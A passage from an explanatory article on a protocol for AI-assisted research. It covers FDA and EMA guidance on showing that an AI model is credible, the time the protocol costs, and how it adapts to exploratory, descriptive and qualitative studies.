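The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends a similar sequence for showing that an AI model is credible: define the question and the model's role, assess the risk, write a plan, carry it out, and report the results along with any deviations. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called it a draft in June 2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that high-level departures had made the pace of further work uncertain. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), written jointly with the FDA, call for traceable and verifiable records of analytical decisions. More detailed European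 guidance on AI in clinical development was still being drafted in June and was planned for completion in 2027, according to meeting notes from EMA (2026).

### The cost, and where the protocol fits poorly

Nobody seems to have timed a workflow like this. For the invented study, a fair guess is that the researcher would spend a day on the question and plan, half a day weighing the criticisms, a day on the tests and half a day reading the code, and that the colleague would spend a day. An agent working alone could return an estimate within an hour. A researcher with only half a day could skip the second programmer and the simulations but keep the estimand, the single specification, the decision rule and the timestamp, which take little time and block most opportunities to pick a result.

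Detailed plans also take time to read. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, criticises a preregistration that ran to 6,247 words, longer than many papers. Only an assistant needs most of that detail. Freezing the code allows the written plan to be a page or two covering the estimand, the sample, the test and the decision rule, with the code attached for everything else.

The protocol is a poor fit for exploratory work, which aims to find a question worth testing. A researcher can instead let an agent search a random half of the counties, then test its best idea on the other half. Testing on 50 counties instead of 100 raises the standard error from 1.0 point to 1.4. In early-phase drug trials, the EMA accepts exploratory analyses as long as companies interpret them in light of how many they ran.

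Descriptive studies need only part of the protocol. A report on how many teenagers work has no hypothesis to test, so it doesn't need a decision rule. It still needs fixed definitions, because results can depend on them. The stock-market agents, for example, found that trading volume rose when measured in dollars but fell when measured in shares. But the researcher may have to look at the data before choosing sensible categories, and can then publish the figures under each plausible definition.

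Qualitative research fits this procedure worst. A researcher who interviews 30 teenagers about losing work usually develops the categories while reading the transcripts, and fixing them beforehand would defeat the purpose. A dated record of how the categories changed, and why, is more useful here than fixing them in advance. *Registration Forms and Templates*, a guide to OSF's forms, lists one designed for qualitative research. The researcher also can't hand the sorting of passages to an assistant as mere implementation, because deciding which category a passage belongs to is already interpretation and therefore part of the argument.
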